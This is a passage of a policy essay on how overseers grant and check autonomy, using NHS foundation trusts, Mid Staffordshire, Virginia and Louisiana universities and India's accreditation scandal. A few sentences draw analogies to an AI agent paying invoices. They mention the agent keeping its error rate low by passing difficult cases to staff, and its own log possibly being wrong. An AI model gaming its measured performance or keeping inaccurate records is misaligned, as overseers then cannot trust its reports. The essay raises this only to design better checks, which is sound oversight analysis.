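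Allen and colleagues make the best case that foundation status changed something. Boards at the four trusts they studied became more self-reliant and businesslike. They paid more attention to cutting costs and building up surpluses, and saw the power to reinvest those surpluses as one of the status's great advantages. But the study could not show that these changes in how managers thought and worked led to better care. Allen and colleagues attribute foundation trusts' better results to the rule that only better hospitals could join, and they point out that surpluses were easier to build while NHS funding was growing.

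A few hospitals may therefore have gained a good deal from autonomy without raising the average enough for the York researchers to detect. That would be a reason to grant autonomy only to boards with the capacity to use it, which is hard to reconcile with NHS England's aim of extending advanced status to every trust by 2035.

The reply also weakens the government's own claim. If foundation trusts hardly used their autonomy, it cannot have driven substantial improvements in the 2000s. The government can argue that a fuller version would work better, and it may be right, but nobody has tested it. Unless officials say beforehand what would count as real autonomy, they will be able to explain away the next disappointing result in the same way.

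### Naming the decision that will change

An overseer can avoid much of this dispute by writing down, before it grants a freedom, which decision the recipient will now make differently and which measure should show the difference. If the results disappoint, the overseer can then check whether the recipient ever made that decision. For the freedom over pay, this check would have shown that most trusts had not, without the need for eight years of data on infections.

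In a press release on the current scheme, the government says it expects advanced trusts to deliver faster improvements in care, waiting times and productivity, but it does not say which decisions would produce them. Edwards (2025) makes a similar complaint about the plan as a whole in *Has the 10 Year Plan failed to learn lessons from history?*, saying it still lacks a "clear, coherent theory of change".

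The right to reinvest old surpluses might let a trust build an extra operating theatre two years sooner than it otherwise could. Waits for the operations done there should then fall relative to waits at similar trusts that lack advanced status. Lighter planning rounds need a different measure, such as the hours senior managers spend answering requests from the centre.

NHS England is better placed to run such comparisons than its predecessors were. Advanced trusts' monthly reports should spare researchers from collecting accounts one trust at a time. Because trusts are joining in waves, those still waiting can serve as a comparison group. That group will shrink as more trusts join and disappear if the 2035 target is met, so the next few years are the useful time to measure.

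The same exercise works for an AI agent. If a business lets an agent pay small invoices without approval, the permission changes the decision to pay, and the effect should show in how soon suppliers are paid and how many payments are wrong. If staff still read every invoice before the agent pays it, the permission has achieved no more than freedom over pay did at a hospital that kept the national contracts.

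## Setting and checking the entry test

After an overseer decides which freedom to grant and what it should achieve, it must decide who qualifies. The entry test must separate capable candidates from weak ones, and keep doing so after candidates learn what it measures. The NHS has had trouble with both. In 2008 a hospital with dangerously poor emergency care passed a long assessment and became a foundation trust, and hospitals and ambulance services learned to get good ratings without giving equally good care.

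### How trusts gamed the star ratings

From 2001 to 2005, the number of stars an NHS trust received each year depended largely on a few key targets, most of them about waiting times. Hospitals that applied for foundation status had to keep all three stars while officials considered the application. The health minister Warner (2005) told Parliament that 32 trusts had passed the preliminary stage in January 2005, but that each had to keep its three stars that summer to go further. A trust that missed a key target could therefore lose a star, which would end its application.

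Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined how trusts responded to star ratings in *What's measured is what matters* (2006). Some of the improvement they found was probably real. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only about 40% until the target began to count towards their star ratings. By March 2003, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

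Altered records accounted for part of that gain. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. A service could improve its score by classing hard-to-reach calls as less urgent, without getting an ambulance to anyone sooner.

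Emergency departments had a target of treating patients and then admitting or discharging them within four hours. In 2004/05 hospitals reported meeting it for 96% of patients, but in an independent survey only 77% of patients said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department. Patients' memories are imprecise, and some may have started counting before the hospital did, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure how many records were false. It was still large enough to justify an assessor asking hospitals to explain it.

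Trusts could also do harm while reporting accurate figures. Bevan and Hood describe an eye hospital in Bristol whose rating took account of waiting times for new outpatients but not for follow-up appointments. The hospital met its targets for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and at least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

A target can distort priorities even when staff neglect nobody, because an improvement that doesn't move a patient across the threshold doesn't raise the score. Suppose 100 patients visit an emergency department with a four-hour target. Eighty leave within four hours, ten after four hours and ten minutes, and ten after nine hours. If staff shorten the stays that just missed the target by 15 minutes each, the score rises from 80% to 90% and patients save two and a half hours in total. If staff instead cut the nine-hour stays to five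 hours, patients save 40 hours in total, but the score stays at 80%.

An overseer needs a different check for each of these problems. It can catch altered records by comparing them with a source that the trust does not control, such as a patient survey. That comparison would have found nothing wrong at the Bristol eye hospital, where finding the problem meant asking what was happening to the patients the target left out. The threshold problem is easier to fix, because the overseer can look at average and longest waits as well as the percentage of patients seen within the target time.

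### What Monitor missed at Mid Staffordshire

On 1 February 2008 Monitor, the independent regulator of foundation trusts, authorised Mid Staffordshire, which ran Stafford Hospital, as a foundation trust. The following month the Healthcare Commission, then the national care inspectorate, began investigating the trust's emergency care. Its March 2009 report, *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust*, describes deficiencies at "virtually every stage" of that care.

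Receptionists with no clinical training were usually the first to assess patients arriving in A&E. Nurses on the emergency assessment unit had not been trained to read some of its heart monitors, which were sometimes switched off. The hospital ran only one emergency operating list at weekends, so a patient who arrived on Friday with a broken hip might wait until Monday or Tuesday for surgery and go without food or drink for many hours each day.

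The four-hour target made some of this worse. The Healthcare Commission found that doctors had to leave seriously ill patients to treat people with minor ailments who were about to exceed the limit. Staff also moved patients to "stop the clock", putting them in another unit where no one was assigned to monitor them. As at the Bristol eye hospital, the trust protected its measured performance by giving some patients worse care.

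Monitor's assessment was poorly designed to detect poor care. Monitor checked whether an applicant was legally constituted, well governed and financially viable. To judge quality, it relied mainly on whether the applicant met national targets and core standards. But staff were distorting care to meet the targets, and trusts declared their own compliance with the core standards, with inspectors visiting only a minority to check.

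The Healthcare Commission had better evidence. In the summer and autumn of 2007, its analysis of death rates across England produced a series of alerts about particular conditions and operations at Mid Staffordshire. The trust eventually had 11 alerts, seven of them before the investigation began, and the Commission called that number unprecedented.

Inspectors then calculated a standardised mortality ratio for adults admitted as emergencies. This is 100 times the number of deaths divided by the number expected at similar trusts, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and medical condition. In each of the three years to March 2008, the trust's ratio was between 127 and 145, so at least 27% more patients died than expected. Inspectors put the probability that chance explained these results at less than 5%. A high ratio doesn't show which deaths better care would have prevented, but it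 is a good reason to investigate.

One warning had been public since April 2007, when Dr Foster, a company that analyses health data, published a mortality ratio of 127 for the whole hospital in 2005/06. The trust suspected that poor record-keeping had inflated the figure and put much of its effort into testing that idea. The suspicion was plausible, because the Healthcare Commission warns that alerts can come from data errors, and the trust's records were poor. But the trust could not supply enough detail to support its explanation. It also could not produce an accurate record of its own clinical work, which should have counted against an applicant that claimed to be well governed.

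Monitor authorised the trust without knowing about the Commission's alerts, and later accepted that it would not have done so had it known what the inspectors knew. If it had known about the unexplained alerts, it could have avoided the mistake by waiting, even without proof of bad care. A delay of two months would have taken the decision past the start of the investigation.

### What the trust gave up to qualify

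Mid Staffordshire's preparations also made its care worse. In 2006/07 the trust set out to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover, and cut more than 150 posts, according to the Healthcare Commission. Its wards were already short of nurses. An assessor who looks mainly at financial viability will count such savings in the applicant's favour.

Robert Francis, who led the public inquiry into the trust, concluded in 2013 that its managers had sacrificed acceptable care to pursue waiting targets, financial balance and foundation status. The trust would have had to balance its books even if it had never applied, so it is impossible to know how many posts it cut for the application. But the entry test rewarded the savings without assessing their effect on patients.

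Something similar happened at Liverpool Community Health, which provided district nursing and other services outside hospital. Bill Kirkup's independent review (2018) found that the trust pursued unrealistic savings as it sought foundation status. Patients suffered avoidable harm, while managers played down the problems. The trust never gained the status, so a stricter final decision could not have prevented the harm. To prevent such harm, an overseer has to examine candidates' savings while they prepare to apply.

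### How Monitor repaired the test

Monitor asked KPMG, its internal auditor, to find out what had gone wrong. KPMG made 14 recommendations in September 2009, two of which concerned the entry test. The others covered how Monitor watched trusts after authorising them, when it intervened, and how it worked with other regulators. One of these was to document its decisions not to intervene. Monitor accepted all 14, and its *Update on progress following the Internal Audit report Learnings and Implications* (2010) describes what it did next.

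The main fix to the entry test was to require a formal letter from the Care Quality Commission, the inspectorate that replaced the Healthcare Commission in April 2009. By September 2009 Monitor was already asking the Commission about quality concerns at two points in each assessment, so the improvement was to specify what the answer had to cover. The Commission now had to give its latest judgement of the trust's compliance. It also had to confirm that it knew of no risk, from any source, that would trigger a review, and that no enforcement or investigation was under way or about to begin.

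The wording covered "preliminary investigations into mortality outliers", meaning trusts with unusual death rates. This mattered because in January 2008 the Healthcare Commission had alerts about Mid Staffordshire but had not yet opened a formal investigation. A letter that ruled out only formal investigations would have been accurate but would not have disclosed those alerts.

From January 2010 the Department of Health also had to confirm in writing that it knew of nothing new that might have changed ministers' support for an application. If either letter raised a problem that could affect the decision, Monitor would probably delay deciding until the problem was resolved.

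Monitor also started to examine how applicants planned to save money. Applicants had to show that they had assessed the effect of savings on patients, explain how clinicians were involved, and name the measures that would give early warning of harm. The papers for the board's interview with Monitor now included the effect of savings on staff numbers. Assessors also interviewed people below board level, so they could hear about problems that directors did not know about or preferred not to mention.

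These changes would have made Mid Staffordshire much harder to approve, but the new test still had weaknesses. A trust could pass with "moderate" concerns about its care if the inspectorate had high confidence in its capacity. Monitor also chose not to recruit clinicians to its assessment team, though it would call on clinical experts when necessary and send an outside audit firm to higher-risk applicants. It agreed to give significant weight to the inspectorate's assurance, to avoid duplicating its work. That was sensible, but if the inspectorate missed a failing hospital, Monitor would probably miss it too.

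### The 2026 entry test

NHS England's *Advanced Foundation Trust Programme policy framework* promises that officials will reject trusts that "prioritise status over care quality". How well they can do this depends on the evidence they collect.

NHS England consulted on a draft of the test from November 2025 to January 2026 and received 32 responses. 47% of respondents thought the eligibility criteria were enough to select the right trusts, while 34% did not. The final guide differs from the draft in several ways.

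| Requirement | Draft, November 2025 | Final guide, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Care Quality Commission rating | "Good" or "outstanding" for leadership | "Good" or "outstanding" in the latest trust-level assessment, or "requires improvement" if that rating is over three years old and the trust commissions an independent governance review |
| Quality scores in the NHS Oversight Framework | None | 3 or better in both quality areas for two consecutive quarters |
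| Maternity and newborn care | No separate condition | The trust is not receiving support from the national improvement team |
| The inspectorate's latest intelligence | "No issues raised" | "No material substantiated concerns" |

The change to the ratings rule responds to a fair complaint that some trusts that had improved still held an old "requires improvement" rating, because trusts cannot choose when inspectors visit. Respondents also pointed out that an old "good" rating might be out of date, but NHS England does not require a new governance review in that case. An outdated "good" rating is the more dangerous error for an entry test, because it can admit a trust that has declined since its last inspection. The new quality scores give only a little protection. They run from 1, the best, to 4, so requiring 3 or better excludes only the weakest trusts.

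The new wording about information from the inspectorate is more worrying. Before inviting a trust to apply, NHS England checks whether the Care Quality Commission has any "material substantiated concerns" about it. In January 2008 the alerts about Mid Staffordshire were material, but nobody had substantiated them, so the trust could have passed this check.

A later check might have stopped it. Before NHS England decides, the inspectorate must send a letter setting out what it currently knows about the trust and how much that matters for the application. NHS England can postpone the decision if the letter raises a problem. This letter is broader than the 2010 one, which asked for specific confirmations, so it can include evidence that nobody thought to ask for, but it also leaves the inspectorate more room to be vague. NHS England could get the benefits of both by keeping the open letter and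 adding the old question about preliminary investigations.

Respondents also doubted that two quarters in the top two segments showed sustained performance. NHS England kept that threshold but now requires trusts to keep meeting it throughout the assessment, barring exceptional circumstances. Since an assessment takes at least four months, a successful trust will normally have performed well for at least ten months. That makes a lucky quarter less of a problem, though ten months is still a short record for a status that officials might not review for five years.

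### What a board's signature is worth

NHS England doesn't let an applicant's board change the wording of the statements the board certifies. If a board cannot sign a statement, it must explain why and say how it plans to fix the problem. One statement requires the board to explain how it would use its new freedoms, which could later help an evaluator identify which decisions were supposed to change.

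Signed statements make clear who is responsible and discourage directors from hiding what they know. They are much less useful when directors don't know about a problem. A board that believed its high death rate came from bad record-keeping could have honestly signed a statement that its care was good.

NHS England therefore has to check the signatures against other evidence. Assessors can interview senior clinicians and read staff surveys. They also ask for drafts of outside reviews of the trust, which are useful because a trust may persuade reviewers to soften their criticism in the final version. During the assessment, the trust must report departures of key staff, serious safety incidents and any worsening of its finances. Just before the decision, its managers must confirm in writing that they have disclosed all relevant information.

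The evidence used can still favour boards that are good at producing documents over boards that are good at running hospitals. Respondents complained that the draft's examples of evidence were mostly plans and strategies, with less about results for patients. NHS England added examples of outcome measures, but each board still decides what evidence it needs before signing.

### The first results

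NHS England's *Advanced foundation trusts* lists the eight candidates for the first wave. Healthcare Management's *NHS England announces first advanced foundation trusts* names the six that gained the status: Alder Hey Children's, Berkshire Healthcare, Central London Community Healthcare, Dorset HealthCare, Northamptonshire Healthcare and Northumbria Healthcare.

The other two, Norfolk Community Health and Care and Cambridgeshire Community Services, were planning to merge. The assessors did not reject them, and the Norfolk trust's *CCS and NCH&C chosen to become an Advanced Foundation Trust* explains that they would move to advanced status after the merger. NHS England's *East of England Community Health and Care NHS Trust* records that on 1 April 2026 the Cambridgeshire trust dissolved and transferred its staff and services to the Norfolk trust, which took a new name. The merged trust was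 not among the first six approvals.

All six candidates that remained separate passed. NHS England had chosen them for their strong results, so their success doesn't mean the test was easy. The Christie (2026), the cancer centre approved in the second wave, had been in the top segment in every quarter of 2025/26 before its selection in July. But because every candidate approved so far was hand-picked, we don't yet know whether the test can identify a bad one.

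Most of the selection happens before a formal application, when regional officials judge whether an eligible trust is ready. This saves weak candidates from applying in vain, but it also hides much of the evidence about how strict the test is. NHS England could fix this by publishing how many eligible trusts its regional teams hold back each year, and why.

### A test that everyone is supposed to pass

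The aim for every trust to hold advanced status by 2035 is hard to reconcile with this test. Consultation respondents pointed out that the oversight framework currently puts roughly equal numbers of trusts in each segment. Only about half of trusts can therefore be in the top two segments at any time, however much the NHS as a whole improves.

The goal is possible in theory under those rules, because a trust can keep its status after it falls in the rankings. Every trust could take a turn in the top half and apply then. But advanced status would then show only that a trust had once been in the top half for long enough to pass.

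NHS England plans to replace the relative rankings with defined boundaries, so that trusts know what performance they need to reach. This is a better basis for an entry test because one trust's success no longer depends on another's failure, but it also makes the test easier to relax. If too few trusts are on course to qualify by 2035, officials can lower the boundary, and the number of advanced trusts will rise without any improvement in care.

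England has roughly 200 NHS trusts, so NHS England or its successor would need to approve more than 20 a year. That is faster than the original programme, which averaged about 18 a year up to 2012. Ministers wanted all the remaining trusts approved by 2014, but they missed that deadline.

NHS England's board currently decides applications, but the government plans to abolish the organisation. After that, according to NHS England, ministers will decide applications on the advice of an independent panel. Those ministers could be answerable for both the strictness of the test and the number of trusts that pass it. Monitor was independent of ministers and still approved Mid Staffordshire, so independence does not guarantee a good decision. But publishing the panel's advice on each application would at least show when a minister had overruled it.

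Wanting every trust to be good enough for autonomy is reasonable, and a universal goal might encourage officials to help weaker trusts instead of just rewarding strong ones. The danger comes from adding a deadline. If the government can't meet the deadline without lowering the standard, it should postpone the deadline.

### Checks on a new entry test

An entry test should include at least one important measure that candidates do not report themselves. In the Healthcare Commission's 2007 survey of inpatients, Mid Staffordshire was in the worst 20% of trusts for 39 of 62 questions, when about 12 would be typical. Answers to similar questions tend to move together, so these were not 39 independent warnings, but they were hard to reconcile with the idea that the trust deserved more freedom. The survey covered care in 2007, before Monitor's decision, though Monitor might have had to ask for early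 results. For an AI agent that pays invoices, bank records and supplier complaints could provide such a measure, since a faulty agent's own log may also be wrong.

The overseer should also ask everyone else who oversees the candidate what they know, including what they suspect but have not confirmed. Monitor planned to consult the health ombudsman, the national patient safety agency and local purchasers of care as well as the inspectorate. Specific written questions work best, because people who are asked "Do you have any concerns?" tend to mention only what they can prove. An unconfirmed warning should usually delay the decision until someone has investigated it. This will sometimes hold up a good candidate for a few months, but that is much less harmful than giving a failing hospital more freedom. A business considering an AI agent could put the same questions to other businesses that use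 the same model.

Finally, the overseer should find out what the candidate cut or neglected to qualify. For a hospital, it could compare staffing, follow-up appointments and other unmeasured work with their levels two or three years before the application. Some cuts will have been sensible, so the overseer should ask the clinicians who worked with them, without their managers present. An AI agent that pays invoices can keep its error rate low by passing every difficult one to staff. Before letting the agent pay more invoices alone, the business should count the ones it passed on and check whether it can handle them.

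## Choosing which controls to relax

Passing an entry test doesn't show that a candidate can handle every freedom an overseer could grant, because its record may be good evidence about some freedoms and irrelevant to others. Universities are useful for studying which controls to relax because governments have listed the specific freedoms they grant. Virginia gave universities with strong finances control over building, purchasing and staff. Louisiana let colleges raise tuition if they met graduation targets, and India grants freedoms largely according to an accreditation score.

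### Virginia's bargain with its universities

In the early 2000s, the University of Virginia, Virginia Tech and the College of William and Mary asked the state to make them "chartered universities". They would have stopped being state agencies, set their own tuition and written their own rules for construction, purchasing and personnel.

The universities mainly wanted control over tuition, according to JLARC's *Two-Year Review of Initial Higher Education Management Agreements* (2008), a report by the auditors of Virginia's legislature. University boards already had the legal power to set tuition, but the governor or legislature capped, froze or cut it every year from 1995 to 2002. The state then cut its funding for higher education by 22% for 2002/03.

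The universities also resented having to ask permission for small things. If rain threatened an outdoor event, the University of Virginia had to pay the Department of General Services $300 to review its request to put up a tent, and approval often came after the event was over. The department replied that the university could have applied in advance for authority to handle such cases but never had.

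Governor Mark Warner instead wanted universities to commit to state goals such as wider access and affordable tuition. The Restructured Higher Education Act of 2005 combined the two proposals. Every public university remained a state agency, and the legislature kept its power to override tuition decisions. In return for accepting what became 12 state goals, universities could gain autonomy at three levels.

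A university reached the first level as soon as its board passed a resolution accepting the goals, but it gained little new freedom. At the second level, it could negotiate control over two of three areas: purchasing, building and information technology. At the third, it signed a management agreement that also covered leases, staff and finance. To qualify, it had to show advanced managerial competence and hold a credit rating of at least AA-, which means a rating agency considers it very likely to repay its debts.

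The three original applicants began operating under management agreements in July 2006, and Virginia Commonwealth University joined them two years later. A timeline from the Virginia House Appropriations Committee (2007) lists a moratorium on further decentralisation that year. Six institutions then signed second-level agreements in 2009, according to *Planning & Performance*, a page from the State Council of Higher Education for Virginia (SCHEV), which coordinates the state's universities.

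### Moving a control instead of removing it

The management agreements abolished few controls. In most areas, the state stopped approving decisions in advance and either checked them afterwards or let the university do the checking.

The universities no longer had to follow the state's purchasing law, for example, but the agreements contained many of the same rules, and state auditors examined a random sample of contracts. The universities could issue bonds without the state's consent if taxpayers did not back the debt, but they had to tell the state treasurer first. They could design their own personnel systems, although salaried non-faculty staff could still use the state's grievance procedure.

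The universities could start IT projects costing more than $1 million without approval, but the state's chief information officer kept the power to stop failing ones. The state's IT agency doubted this power would be much use. The University of Virginia sent in its quarterly project reports as required, but the agency said they lacked the detail needed to spot a project in trouble. An overseer that gives up advance approval and relies on a power to intervene needs to specify what information it will receive.

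The agreements also exempted the universities from reporting security breaches to the IT agency within 24 hours, as other institutions had to. This was a poor control to relax. A report takes little time, and other institutions may need the warning to protect themselves. Reporting breaches also has nothing to do with whether a university can manage its own projects.

Building safety caused the most trouble. A university could appoint its own official to certify that new buildings met the building code, as long as that person worked full time, held professional qualifications and reported directly to the university's board. William and Mary first gave the job to an associate vice president. The Department of General Services objected, and a 2008 bill that would have let building officials perform other functions on the same project failed. The university then hired a separate official.

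The department later inspected three projects at William and Mary and three at the University of Virginia. It reported deficiencies in all six projects and considered a few of the deficiencies possibly hazardous. One was a plastic duct for hazardous gas in a science building, where the department said the code required steel. William and Mary's official replied that the acid used in the laboratory would corrode steel. The inspectors had not asked about this before writing their report.

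The universities also argued that the department had no right to second-guess individual decisions and should check only their officials' qualifications and procedures. The 2005 Act had made the officials "subject to review" without saying what a review should cover or how often it should happen. The state should have settled this before it handed over the control. The state fire marshal still had to agree before anyone could occupy a new building, so its safety never depended entirely on someone the university employed.

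### Savings, tuition and access

The universities estimated that the agreements had saved them about $6.9 million. Virginia Tech attributed $4.4 million of this to starting projects without waiting for the state's budget process. The University of Virginia and William and Mary put their combined savings from faster safety reviews at nearly $2.5 million in one year. They calculated this from the number of days saved and how fast construction costs were rising.

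These figures are too uncertain to show whether the agreements saved money. An in-house review team costs a university at least $500,000 a year, so two teams would offset at least $1 million of the $2.5 million, although the universities also stopped paying the state for some reviews. The universities also counted about $143,000 in avoided IT fees as a benefit, but the state's IT agency lost that income. JLARC considered it too early for a full analysis and pointed out that the two agencies most critical of the agreements had both lost revenue because of them. The universities had just as clear an interest in reporting large savings.

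There is even less evidence on tuition. Affordability was one of the state's goals, but by the 2008 assessment the state had not finished developing a measure of it. JLARC reported that in 2006/07, Virginia Tech students from families earning less than $40,000 had an average of $13,453 a year from all sources, including loans, to meet costs of $17,613. Over the next two years, increases in tuition, fees, room and board added $1,935 to those costs. JLARC did not compare these increases with those at universities without agreements, so the figures don't show that autonomy made university less affordable.

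All three universities met the state's standard on access, but the measure was badly designed. It counted a student once if they belonged to certain racial or ethnic minorities, received a federal grant for low-income students or came from an area that sent few people to university. A university could therefore improve its score while admitting fewer poor students. JLARC found that the number or share of low-income students had fallen at all three universities. Most of the 16 years of data predated the agreements, so autonomy did not start the decline, but the access measure would not have revealed it if autonomy had made the decline worse.

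Rutherford (2021), in *Autonomy and Higher Education*, compared Virginia Commonwealth University in the three years to 2008 with its years under a management agreement, from 2009 to 2015. Under the agreement, the student body was more diverse, and administrators and managers made up a smaller share of staff. This is encouraging, but a recession began at about the same time as the agreement, and we can't separate their effects by studying one university.

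### How often Virginia refused certification

Virginia's universities must also pass a regular assessment. SCHEV assesses each institution against a set of education measures, and state finance officials assess its management. Certified institutions keep the interest on their tuition income, any state money left at the end of the year, and some small rebates. In 2006/07 these benefits were worth $59.2 million across the system.

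Early proposals for the assessment were strict. SCHEV's *Institutional Performance Standards* included an absolute minimum for every measure. But by the 2009 round, according to a SCHEV presentation, each institution was developing its own targets and the margin by which it could miss them, subject to SCHEV's approval.

SCHEV certified every institution in 2011 (*Annual Report on Certification of Institutions*, 2011) and again in 2014 and 2016 (SCHEV, 2014; SCHEV, 2016), although Norfolk State University's 2014 certification depended on the result of a financial audit.

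Later rounds were a little tougher. In SCHEV's *Institutional Performance Standards (IPS) Review 2020 Results* (2020), Norfolk State missed five of the six education measures but was still certified for the full two years. Virginia State University had similar education results but also scored 78% on the financial and administrative standards, below the 80% pass mark. SCHEV certified it for one probationary year.

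In 2022 seven institutions missed at least three education measures. SCHEV's *Institutional Performance Standards (IPS) Review 2022 Results* (2022) attributes much of this to the pandemic. SCHEV certified the seven for one year and asked each for a plan to improve. One of them was Virginia Commonwealth, which had the highest level of autonomy. Fleming's *Assessments of the performance of public institutions of higher education* (2024) lists 13 institutions with two-year certificates and four with one-year certificates.

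SCHEV did not refuse any institution outright in these six rounds. According to minutes in SCHEV's *Council Orientation* (2024), a council member asked in September 2024 whether missing the standards would harm the four institutions, and a staff member replied that it would not affect their finances or accreditation at that point. In the preliminary results in SCHEV's *Agenda Book* (2026), only two institutions met all six measures.

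Some of this leniency is reasonable. Four of the measures compare enrolment or degrees with the institution's own projections, so a well-run university can fail because it made a bad forecast. Withholding money would also hurt its students. But an assessment that so rarely has consequences gives universities little reason to improve.

The assessment also has little to do with the freedoms in the management agreements. A university that attracts fewer transfer students isn't necessarily bad at managing construction. SCHEV's treatment of Virginia State and Norfolk State in 2020 therefore made more sense than its formal criteria, because the financial score was better evidence of how the universities would handle money. The Virginia General Assembly was wrong to tie operating authority more closely to educational performance by requiring institutions to adopt another education measure for any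 new authority they gained.

Some measures in the original management agreements fitted the freedoms better. One limited debt payments to 7% of operating expenses, which bears directly on whether a university is borrowing too much. But the measure for safety reviews was whether the university completed them within 21 days, and a university could meet that target by checking its plans less carefully.

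### Louisiana's graduation targets

Colleges in Louisiana had more money at stake if they missed their targets. In 2010 the state passed the Granting Resources and Autonomy for Diplomas Act, or GRAD Act, which let public colleges raise tuition without the legislature's approval if they signed performance agreements and met their targets. They could raise it by up to 5% in the first year, according to the Louisiana Legislature. A year later, lawmakers added freedoms in budgeting, building, insurance and purchasing.

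The agreements covered many objectives, but a college could not pass without meeting its targets for student success, such as graduation and retention rates. Larry Tremblay, a state higher education official, said in the LSU Reveille's *Grad Act allows for tuition increase*, "If an institution doesn't pass the student success standards, then they don't pass." That year Louisiana State University passed and could raise tuition by 10%. Its Eunice campus missed three of its five student success targets and was the only institution to fail.

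In another year, three Southern University campuses failed, although every institution had passed the year before, according to KSL's *3 SU campuses fail to meet GRAD Act requirements*. The university's law school appealed for permission to raise tuition anyway, but the state's higher education board refused. The law school's chancellor said the decision would hurt its budget and that the school gave many underprivileged students an opportunity to study.

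One failure can reduce a college's income for years. Suppose a college charges $5,000 and may raise tuition by 10% in every year that it passes. After five years, it can charge about $8,050 if it passed every time, but only about $7,320 if it failed once. Unless the state lets it catch up, the college that failed will stay 9% behind those that passed every time. The colleges most likely to lose this income are the ones that most need it to help their students graduate.

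Louisiana's results were at least more informative than Virginia's, because colleges sometimes failed. But graduation rates are poor evidence that a college will set fair prices, since a college with excellent rates can still charge more than poor students can afford. It may even raise its graduation rate by admitting fewer poor students, though the Act made this harder by also setting targets for the number of students completing their programmes.

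The freedom to set tuition also differs from most others because the university gains from misusing it. Overpaying for equipment wastes the university's own money, but overcharging students gives it more to spend. The state therefore has a reason to keep some control over tuition even at a university it considers very well run.

### India's top grade

In India, a university can gain many freedoms through a single result. Under 2018 regulations from the University Grants Commission, the national regulator, a university can enter the top category of "graded autonomy" by scoring at least 3.51 out of 4 (the highest grade, A++) from the National Assessment and Accreditation Council (NAAC), or by placing high in certain world rankings. Universities in this category can start courses and departments in their existing fields without the commission's approval, provided they don't ask it for money.

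On 1 February 2025, India's Central Bureau of Investigation arrested the chairman and six other members of a NAAC inspection committee. The bureau said it had recovered cash, gold, mobile phones and laptops that office-bearers of an educational foundation had allegedly given to the inspectors, according to The Free Press Journal's *CBI Arrests Chairman & Six Other Members Of NAAC Inspection Committee* (2025). Careers360's *NAAC inspection committee chairman, JNU professor among 10 held by CBI* (2025) put total arrests at ten.

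The foundation, KLEF, runs a university that already had an A++ grade and was due for reaccreditation. Investigators registered a case of criminal conspiracy and offences under the Prevention of Corruption Act, according to the Andhra Pradesh High Court's order in *Koneru Satyanarayana Versus Supdt. of Police*. The order concerned one accused person's bail application and did not decide whether anyone was guilty.

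NAAC acted before any trial. By March 2025, it had removed all seven assessors for life, cancelled KLEF's reaccreditation and barred the university from reapplying for five years, India's Ministry of Education told Parliament in *Functioning of NAAC* (2025). These penalties are severe, but they don't change how much the top grade is worth to the next applicant.

The case doesn't prove that graded autonomy leads to bribery, because a top grade also brings prestige and helps a university attract students, so it would be worth having even without the freedoms. But when a regulator attaches freedoms to an existing grade, it gives universities another reason to cheat without making the grade more reliable. The incentive continues after a university qualifies, because it could lose those freedoms at the next assessment.

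An overseer can limit the damage by attaching different freedoms to different tests. Suppose a university values four freedoms at 25 each. If one committee's grade unlocks all four, a corrupt university would pay up to 100 for a passing grade. If four separate bodies each control one freedom, corrupting any one of them is worth only 25, and the other three can still notice that something is wrong. Separate tests cost more to run, but each can measure something relevant to the freedom it unlocks.

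### Comparing the controls

Before relaxing a control, an overseer should know how much harm a mistake could cause, whether anyone could undo it and how soon it would be noticed. The overseer should also check whether the entry test measures anything relevant. The table applies these questions to six controls in Virginia, using the AA- credit rating as the entry test. The answers in the table are judgements, and another state might reasonably change some of them.

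| Control | Harm if the university errs | Can anyone undo it? | When would it show? | Does a good credit rating predict good use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of routine purchases | Overpayment or unfair treatment of suppliers | Mostly, at the next contract | Within a year, if auditors sample contracts | Partly |
| Approval of borrowing | Debts that the university struggles to repay | Rarely | After several years | Yes |
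| Approval of large IT projects | Wasted money and systems that don't work | The state can stop the project but not recover the money | Within months, if progress reports are detailed | Hardly |
| Building safety checks | Injury or death | No | Perhaps only in a fire | No |
| Limits on tuition | Poorer students pay more or stay away | Tuition can fall, but many of those students won't return | At the next intake, if someone records family income | No |
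| Prompt reporting of security breaches | Stolen data and attacks on other institutions | No | Perhaps never | No |

Controls on routine purchasing are the easiest to relax, because mistakes are usually small and auditors can find them quickly. Borrowing is riskier, but the entry test measures the right thing for it, and a limit on total debt can contain the damage. The overseer should consider all four columns together, because a freedom whose misuse would be hard to reverse may still be safe to grant if the candidate's record is strong evidence that it will use that freedom well.

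Virginia needed a different test for IT projects. The state's IT agency wanted to evaluate each university's project management before granting this freedom, and it was especially worried about William and Mary, where a major project had failed in 2001. The university replied that its internal auditor had found the problem, that it had then ended the project itself, and that its second attempt had succeeded. That history is better evidence of competence than a credit rating, and an assessor could have asked every applicant for a similar account.

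The university can do most of the work on building safety, but however good its record is, someone who doesn't answer to it should inspect the building before people move in. Similarly, thousands of correctly paid invoices are no evidence that an AI agent can safely change a supplier's bank details, so an overseer should require a separate test or a person's approval for that action.

The table leaves out harm that appears only when many institutions use the same freedom. Virginia's IT agency complained that the agreements made it harder to persuade universities to share computer systems. Even if each university chose a sensible system for itself, the state would pay for several where one would have done. This problem can't be seen in any one university's record. The overseer has to consider what would happen if every institution qualified, especially in a scheme like the NHS's, where that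 is the goal.

The state should also consider how much of a burden a control imposes. Making a university wait for permission to put up a tent is annoying and prevents very little harm, so the state could drop that rule for every university, whatever its record. Reporting a security breach takes almost no effort and may be the only way the state learns that something has gone wrong, so even universities with the best records should have to do it.

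## Deciding how often to look again

An entry test shows how well a school, hospital or university was doing at the time. The result becomes a poorer guide each year as people leave and circumstances change, so an overseer has to decide how long to rely on it. The exemption that England's Department for Education gave in 2012 to schools with the top grade, "outstanding", was extreme because it set no date for looking at them again.

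### Eight years without routine inspection

Michael Gove, then education secretary, wanted to free the best schools from the "burden" of inspection, according to Whittaker's *Four in five 'outstanding' schools lose top Ofsted grade*. The exemption covered mainstream primary and secondary schools and lasted until November 2020.

Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) explains that officials assessed each exempt school's risk using complaints and data on its performance, staff and circumstances. They could send inspectors if the assessment raised concerns or the school changed significantly, for example by taking on an extra age group. Many exempt schools became academies, which are outside local authority control and legally count as new schools, but the government let them inherit the exemption.

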